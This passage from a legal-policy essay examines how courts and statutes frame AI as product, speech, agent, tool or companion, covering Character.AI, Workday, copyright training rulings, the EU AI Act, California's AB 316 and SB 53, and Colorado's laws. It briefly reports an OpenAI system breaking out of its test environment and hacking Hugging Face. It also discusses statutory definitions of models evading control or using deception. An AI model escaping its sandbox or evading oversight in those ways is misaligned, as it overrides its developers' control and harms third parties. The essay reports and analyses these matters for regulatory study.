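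Whether Section 230 protects the output of generative AI remains an open question. An undated article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reports that no court had explicitly extended the law that far. Character.AI did not plead Section 230 in the case described below, which a source quoted by Fortune (2025) took as a sign that it probably isn't a valid defence for chatbots. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that courts are becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 at an early stage. Blavin represented Character.AI's developer, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate that trend.

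Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, falsely linked two publishing companies to scams and subscription traps. Vetrugno (2026), in *A German Ruling on AI Overviews*, explains that German courts have long treated search engines as indirect interferers, who have lighter duties than direct interferers. On 28 May 2026, a Munich court instead classified Google as a direct interferer and issued an interim injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

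The court gave three reasons for not treating Google's summaries as search results, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The summaries are in Google's own words, they contained claims that appear in none of the sources, and treating them as search results would leave victims without a legal remedy. The first two reasons concern how closely a summary resembles a list of links, but the third concerns the effect of classifying it as one, so the judges chose the category partly for its consequences. The court also rejected Google's argument that people can check the sources, according to The Decoder (2026), a news site about AI. In Georgia, by contrast, Riehl's ability to check had helped OpenAI.

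### A product or protected speech

Sewell Setzer began using Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters, shortly after he turned 14. He became attached to a character from *Game of Thrones* and later died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with Google.

Character Technologies compared the app to other works that grieving families had blamed for suicides, including Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, Courthouse News reports. Its lawyers argued that "the medium makes no difference" and that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred the suit. Alternatively, they argued that the app was a service and so couldn't be a defective product.

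In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. Her order, quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, treats the app as a product where the claims concern faults in its design, but not where they concern the "ideas or expressions" users find in it. Possible defects included the lack of age checks and of a way to report problems. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She thought the company hadn't explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", or why the cases on video games applied.

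*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, disputes both parts of this reasoning. Goldman argues that stringing words together is speech, and that the sensible question is who is speaking. He suspects the company avoided that question on purpose. It relied on its users' right to receive speech, so it didn't have to call itself the publisher, a claim that might have hurt it in a defamation case. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises Conway's refusal to treat the output as speech.

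Goldman thinks the line between the app and its ideas is also illusory, because nobody can discuss a defect without discussing what the app does. This goes too far, since a court can decide whether an app should check users' ages without reading any conversations. The line is much harder to draw when a character insists that it is a real person, another of Garcia's complaints, because the alleged defect then consists of words.

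The choice between product and speech mattered far more in Garcia's case than the website comparison did in Moffatt's. If Conway had accepted that the app was like a song, the First Amendment might have ended most of the suit. The word "product" mattered less by itself, because Garcia's negligence claim relied on the foreseeable risk the company created by releasing the app and would have survived even if the app had been a service.

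The product comparison did help Garcia's case against Google. Conway allowed her to argue that Google was a component maker, like a firm that makes brakes for another firm's car, because Google had allegedly helped to build the underlying model and integrate it into the app. Goldman fears that any developer who lets other firms use its model could be liable for what they build. Conway also cited an allegation that Google employees had worried in 2021 that users would read too much meaning into a model's text. Bender and colleagues had given a similar warning about "stochastic parrots" that year. Conway used the allegation as evidence of what Google knew, not to classify the app.

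The parties later settled, so no appeal court has reviewed Conway's preliminary ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

### The states' complaints against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built protections for different age groups.

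In these complaints, ChatGPT resembles a bad adviser or a dangerous friend when the states describe the harm, but it is something a company offers to the public with false assurances when they describe OpenAI's wrongdoing. The legal claims depend more on the second description, because a court can compare what OpenAI told parents with what it knew without deciding whether a chatbot can advise anyone. OpenAI could still argue that the answers are protected speech, so the states may not entirely avoid the dispute in Garcia's case.

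Private plaintiffs also compare ChatGPT to an adviser. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a pastor who alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. The comparison helps explain why he might have trusted ChatGPT, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI owed him the duties of a doctor.

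### An employer's agent or a spreadsheet

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination, applies to an employer and "any agent" of the employer. The laws on age and disability discrimination have similar wording.

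O'Hagan Meyer's *Can AI Discriminate?* recounts that Workday compared itself to a firm that teaches people to use Microsoft Excel and then gets blamed for their accounts. Before the hearing, Judge Rita Lin asked the parties whether anyone would be liable, on Workday's reading of the law, if a vendor knowingly sold a tool to exclude graduates of historically black colleges without the employer's knowledge. Like the judges in Munich, she considered what would happen to victims if she accepted the company's comparison.

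In July 2024, Judge Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an "employment agency" but allowed the claim that it was an agent of employers to proceed, according to Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). Under the facts Mobley alleged, employers had handed over part of the hiring process, and the software was "participating in the decisionmaking" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin accepted that the seller of a spreadsheet would not be an agent, even if an employer used it to sort workers by date of birth and remove everyone over 40.

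The agent in this ruling is Workday, a company that people can sue, not the software. Chang blurs the difference in the title of *Algorithm as Agent* and in its closing claim that the algorithm "was always the agent", but most of the essay is about the company. Chang argues that a vendor becomes an agent when an employer gives it the power to decide. If recruiters review a program's recommendations but almost never reject them, the vendor has in effect made the decision.

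The argument that Workday acts as an employer's agent is weakest on control. In the common law, an agent acts subject to the principal's control, but employers can't see how Workday's software ranks people. Chang answers that employers keep a right of control because they can switch off features, overrule decisions or cancel the contract. That may satisfy the definition, but customers have similar powers over many software suppliers. Control therefore can't distinguish Workday from a company that sells spreadsheets, so the distinction has to depend on how much of the decision the employer has handed over.

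The case is ongoing. In May 2025 Lin let it proceed as a nationwide collective action on age discrimination, and Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In June 2026 the court allowed claims that the software may disadvantage disabled people by relying on signs such as gaps in employment, according to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary. The law firm Duane Morris notes that this wasn't a final ruling on the merits.

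The word "agent" matters here because it is in the statute. If Lin had agreed that Workday was like an Excel trainer, Workday would have escaped the claims that depend on its being an agent. She decided the point by looking at which tasks the employers had delegated, not at how closely a program resembles a human recruiter.

In August 2026 federal appeal judges called the AI assistant in Perplexity's browser "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", in a passage quoted by Techdirt. The assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon had blocked it, Perplexity got around the block, and Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges treated the user as the one gaining access and rejected an injunction that Amazon had won in a lower court.

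This doesn't contradict the ruling on Workday, because the appeal judges asked whether software was a person, while Lin asked whether a company was an agent. A program can be a tool under one law while its supplier is an agent under another. Unlike some of the mock jurors, the judges in both cases gave the software no share of the blame.

The tool comparison fits less well when no user asked for the intrusion. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, reports a general consensus that this probably didn't violate the Act, partly because no human decided to break in. If so, a law that depends on finding a person behind the tool works better against people who misuse AI systems than against misaligned systems that act on their own.

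### A collage or a reader

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists called image generators "collage tools" and claimed that the model contained compressed copies of their pictures. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of their claims in October 2023 and told them to explain what they meant by compressed copies. He wanted facts to support the comparison, as well as a statement of what the artists believed about the model. After they added detail, he allowed their main copyright claims to proceed in August 2024.

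AI companies prefer to compare training to reading. American copyright law permits some copying without permission as "fair use", depending partly on how different the new use is and whether it harms the market for the original. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Anthropic's models on authors' books was fair use. He compared the models to a reader who wants to become a writer, and thought that authors had no more grounds to object to competition from them than to schools teaching children to write well.

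Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren. He reasoned that a language model, unlike a child who learns to write, could let one person produce countless competing books with very little effort. But he also ruled for Meta, because the writers who sued presented too little evidence of harm to their sales.

The reader metaphor therefore did not change who won on training, but it did affect the rule. Alsup did not consider a flood of competing books a harm that copyright law prevents, whereas Chhabria did, so authors with better evidence might win under his approach. The metaphor also did not help Anthropic on piracy, since a human reader may not steal books either. Alsup held that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

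In November 2025 two European courts ruled on whether a model contains copies of its training data. The High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy", because the model didn't store the photographs it was trained on. A week later a Munich court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, which ChatGPT could reproduce almost word for word, and that memorising them counted as copying.

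The two courts applied different laws to different models, so both could be right about the facts. A model can retain a famous lyric that appeared thousands of times in its training data but keep no recoverable copy of a photograph that appeared once. Whether a collage or a reader is the better metaphor therefore depends on the work, and a judge can find out by testing what the model reproduces.

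## How laws and regulators describe AI systems

Unlike judges, who have to fit chatbots into existing categories, legislators can write new definitions. A statute can define software as a "product" under one law even if nobody calls it that in conversation. The word's effect then depends on which duties the law attaches to it and who has to carry them out.

### The product

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is modelled on European product-safety law. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, it applies to providers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI systems. Most of these terms would also fit a law on household appliances. Before selling a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, the provider must check it against a list of requirements and attach the CE mark, which also appears on European toys.

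Regulating AI as a product creates overlaps between laws. A lift that uses AI, for example, could fall under both the AI Act and the law on lifts. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 lets officials limit the AI Act where the other law has similar requirements, and it exempts machinery from the Act's direct application. The high-risk rules, the part of the Act that most resembles product law, don't apply yet. The amendment postpones them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside other products, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press statement on the amendment.

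Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024), people harmed by a product don't have to prove carelessness. The directive covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It classes software as a product, whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Character Technologies' argument that its app was a service would therefore have been much weaker under these rules.

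However, information is not a product under the directive. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the same idea to a newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. It held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer could argue that the answer was information, and the injured user could argue that the software had malfunctioned. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, don't settle who would be right.

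The directive also limits claims to injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so Martin, who lost $1,900 when the credit union's assistant closed his savings bond, would have no claim under it. He might have one if the assistant had deleted his family photographs.

The law can treat a system as a product even if it behaves unpredictably. When a European court decides whether a product is defective, it has to consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. Legislators can therefore deal with autonomous behaviour without calling the system an agent.

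EU countries have to write the directive into national law. Only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so by August 2026, and eight more had published bills, according to a later update to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025). In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would also class AI systems as products.

### The autonomous agent

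In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots, which would become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Companies are already legal persons without minds of their own, but a robot would own only what somebody gave it. A manufacturer could give a robot $10,000, let it do $1 million of damage, and leave the victims to share the $10,000. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018, and the Commission never proposed the status. In 2020 Parliament itself took the position that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

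Some American states have ruled out AI personhood in advance, as Idaho did in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law also denies personhood to bodies of water, plants and the weather, which suggests that legislators were at least as concerned about campaigns for the rights of nature as about AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from marrying or owning property.

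These laws prevent an AI system from becoming a defendant, but they don't make anyone else liable. A company could agree that its system isn't a person and still argue that the system acted by itself. California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, targets that argument. Under the new rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46* (as published by Public.Law), a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not claim that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

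In the mock jurors' case of the deleted business records, this rule would stop the company behind the AI system from arguing in its defense that the system acted alone. The company could still present evidence that nobody could have foreseen the deletion.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that influences important decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. If such a decision breaks the state's discrimination laws, the bill divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. If a court found a software vendor 30% at fault for a $100,000 loss and the employer 70%, the vendor would owe $30,000. But the vendor is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to. If the employer had used a shift-planning program to choose whom to hire, the vendor would normally owe nothing.

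The software gets no share of the fault, so a juror who wanted to blame it, as some mock jurors did, would have to blame one or more of the parties instead. Nguyen and colleagues left developers out of their experiment partly because they expected developers and deployers to divide the risk by contract. Colorado restricts such contracts, and a vendor generally can't make an employer pay for the vendor's part in the discrimination. Nguyen and colleagues favour letting a victim collect the whole sum from either firm, but the act creates no new right to do so, and a victim could lose the $30,000 if the vendor went bankrupt.

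The act also settles some arguments about what a system resembles by naming tools it excludes: calculators, spell-checkers, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning. Workday compared itself to a firm that teaches people to use Excel, but it could not rely on the spreadsheet exclusion if its software used machine learning to rank applicants.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it. The state's attorney general published revised draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October.

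### The companion

Laws on companion chatbots need a definition that separates a companion from a customer-service bot. California, New York and the proposed federal GUARD Act each use a different one.

| | California, SB 243 | New York, companion law | GUARD Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operative words | "capable of meeting a user's social needs" | "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" | Designed to encourage simulated friendship, companionship or therapy |
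| Telling users it is AI | If a reasonable person could be misled; known minors also get reminders every three hours | All users, at the start and every three hours | All users, repeatedly |
| Main other duties | A protocol on suicide and self-harm; limits on sexual content for minors | A protocol on suicide and self-harm | Age checks and a ban on companions for minors |
| Who can enforce it | Injured users, who can sue | The attorney general | The government, with criminal penalties for some conduct |
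| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force since 5 November 2025 | Introduced in October 2025 |

The difference between "capable of" and "designed to" matters for general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI sells ChatGPT for tasks such as writing code, but someone may also talk to it every evening about her divorce. California's definition could cover ChatGPT because of what it can do. New York's applies only if a system remembers earlier conversations, asks emotional questions without prompting, and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. A developer might avoid New York's law by removing the unprompted questions, even if users remained just as attached.

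Both laws apply whether or not the chatbot feels anything. According to Brookings, both treat chatbots as products whose design the state can regulate. The companion metaphor determines which systems the laws cover, but the duties resemble those for a risky consumer product, with warnings and a procedure for emergencies.

An earlier version of SB 243 followed the metaphor more closely. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis that also summarises related bills, reports that the June 2025 version would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from offering unpredictable rewards and encouraging more engagement. It would also have required annual audits. Those provisions addressed the worry that companies design companions to make people dependent. Legislators removed them before the bill passed, but kept the notices and the suicide protocol.

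Colorado avoided the word "companion" in the title of its 2026 law, the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services Act. The draft rules of October 2026 also cover this law. EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer organisations asked the state to strengthen the rules.

### Loss of control and misuse

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model has to contribute in one of three ways:

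- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Help with weapons is a clear case of misuse, and evading control is close to misalignment. The clause on unsupervised conduct can cover either. A criminal might start an agent and leave it to attack hospitals, or an agent might attack them in pursuit of a goal that nobody gave it. SB 53 treats these alike because the clause depends on whether someone supervised the agent, not on whose purpose the attack served. If a criminal directed every step of the same attack, the clause wouldn't apply. Other laws would punish him, but SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to plan for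 that risk.

The comparison with a human criminal is also hard to apply. Murder usually requires a guilty state of mind, so a regulator would have to ask what a person who did the same thing would have been thinking. In *AB 316* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection raised a similar problem about civil claims for fraud, defamation and discrimination, which may require proof of intent.

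The same analysis distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In the passive kind, people hand over discretion to a system, perhaps because they assume a machine is fairer than they are. In the active kind, a system undermines human control through deception or manipulation. SB 53's word "evading" fits the active kind. The voluntary code of practice for the EU's AI Act describes loss of control as people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model, which can cover both kinds.

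SB 53 also requires developers to report some incidents to the state, including a model's use of "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls. Loss of control is another reportable category, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. So the break-out of the OpenAI system that hacked Hugging Face would probably have been reportable only if it met another definition, such as the one on deception.

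The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 dealt with misuse more directly. If another person used a model to cause a disaster, the harm counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor and the developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the misuse. Courts already treat a shop that sells a weapon to an obviously dangerous customer in much the same way. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

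### The argument over "decide"

SB 53 places all its duties on developers, although its verbs describe the model as if it were a person trying to escape. Brookings argued in May 2026 that lawmakers should avoid such verbs. In a policy, the phrase "AI makes a decision" blurs the difference between producing an output and choosing to act on it. People choose the training data, the objectives and the threshold above which a score counts as a rejection. Brookings would therefore reserve "decide" for people and institutions, and have statutes say that systems score, rank or classify.

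It also recommends naming the firms involved. Instead of saying "AI verifies identity", a rule could specify which contractor runs a face-matching program, who developed it, and what thresholds apply. Such details make a requirement easier to test. An official who orders a system that can "see an apple" has no way to reject a system that works badly unless the order specifies the lighting and the permitted error rate.

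A statute can name the responsible firm whatever verb it uses, and Brookings concedes that many state laws already do. Colorado's two attempts support this point. The 2024 act covered any AI system that "makes, or is a substantial factor in making," an important decision, which is the wording Brookings dislikes. Yet it required developers of such systems to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). The 2026 act's wording is more precise and closer to Brookings' advice, since it refers to output that people use "to make, guide, or assist a decision", but its duties are lighter. It dropped the duty of care, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that it also dropped the requirements for impact assessments and a risk-management framework.

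Official documents can also describe an AI system both as making decisions and as a tool people use, without changing who is responsible. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary of the new act, refers to cases where the technology "makes a consequential decision". In the act itself, a deployer uses the technology to influence the decision. Under either wording, the deployer must send the rejected applicant an explanation.

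A law's verbs matter more when they determine which systems it covers. Suppose a landlord's program scores prospective tenants and an employee always follows the score. If a law covered only systems that decide, the landlord could argue that the employee makes the decision. Colorado's act covers output that "materially influences" a decision, so the landlord can't avoid the law by having an employee approve every result.

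Lobbyists seem to have noticed which words determine whether a law applies. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks the state to narrow its presumption about when technology has a material influence. A business whose technology doesn't meet that standard has no duties under the act, however the act describes its software.

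### Whether the metaphors came first

If a metaphor caused a law, it should appear early in the record and explain something in the text that other causes don't. The EU's use of "product" mostly fails this test, because an existing legal category explains the word well enough. According to the recitals to the liability directive, legislators were revising a 1985 law whose definition of a product had become unclear, and they aligned its terms with a 2008 decision on the marketing of products. The EU also adopted the directive under its power to keep its internal market working, which suits rules about goods.

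The European Parliament's 2017 resolution, which proposed the status of "electronic person", begins with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague. It is a clear example of a metaphor preceding a legal proposal, but the proposal never became law. The metaphor may have helped to put the question on the agenda, which is one of the stages *AI is Like…* identifies, without affecting what legislators enacted.

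The drafting record of AB 316 is full of comparisons. In its analysis, the Assembly committee likens some AI systems to the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which fetches water until it threatens to flood the workshop. Its example is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in circles and catching fire, because that scored more points than winning. The committee opens by calling autonomous action the hallmark of AI but later calls AI systems "tools used by human beings", and it uses both descriptions to support the bill despite the tension between them.

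Incidents explain the bill's support better. Both sponsors were groups concerned with children's safety. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, justified it by citing cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide" (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025).

California's legislators must have expected some company to blame an autonomous machine, or they wouldn't have forbidden this defence. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it, and the Assembly committee thought that nobody had even used it in California. Both committees cited Air Canada as an example. The phrase "separate legal entity" helped to justify the statute. The Senate analysis, quoting a BBC article, attributes the phrase to the airline, but it was the Canadian tribunal's.

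Lobbying explains why the bill's final text expressly protects evidence on foreseeability. In May 2025 the Assembly committee quoted a colleague's analysis that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI system had acted unforeseeably. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that it might exclude evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The Senate committee replied in June that defendants could still present relevant evidence. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) describes amendments made on 2 September as clarifying the bill's effect on defences and evidence. A week later the Assembly approved the amended bill by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

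In Colorado, political pressure came before the change in terminology. Holland & Knight (2026) recount that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 singled out the 2024 act as excessive, that a large AI developer challenged it in court in April 2026, and that the Justice Department joined the challenge. The Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026) had drafted definitions of "developer" and "deployer" that reappear almost word for word in the new act. Legislators introduced the bill on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the old law was due to take effect. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the new act, objected to how much the old one demanded, calling it "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). "Automated decision-making technology" may also have sounded less threatening to business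 than "high-risk artificial intelligence", but there is no sign in the record that the name led the state to scale back the law.

The history of SB 53 also suggests that lawmakers can change developers' duties while keeping much of a bill's description of AI. SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, referred to a model engaging in conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 kept much of the description but relied mainly on disclosure and incident reports, and Newsom signed it.

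Deaths and lawsuits gave legislators a reason to act on companion chatbots, much as a story about one man's wrongful arrest got state legislators' attention in the email experiment. The word "companion" came from the industry. Replika was advertising an AI companion years before either state had a law. Legislators adopted the word and used it to decide which chatbots to cover.

Incidents and metaphors are hard to separate completely, because legislators learn about an incident from someone's description of it. Krell said that AI had "coaxed" children, which makes the chatbot sound like a person with a purpose. The bill she wrote nevertheless stops companies from blaming the chatbot.
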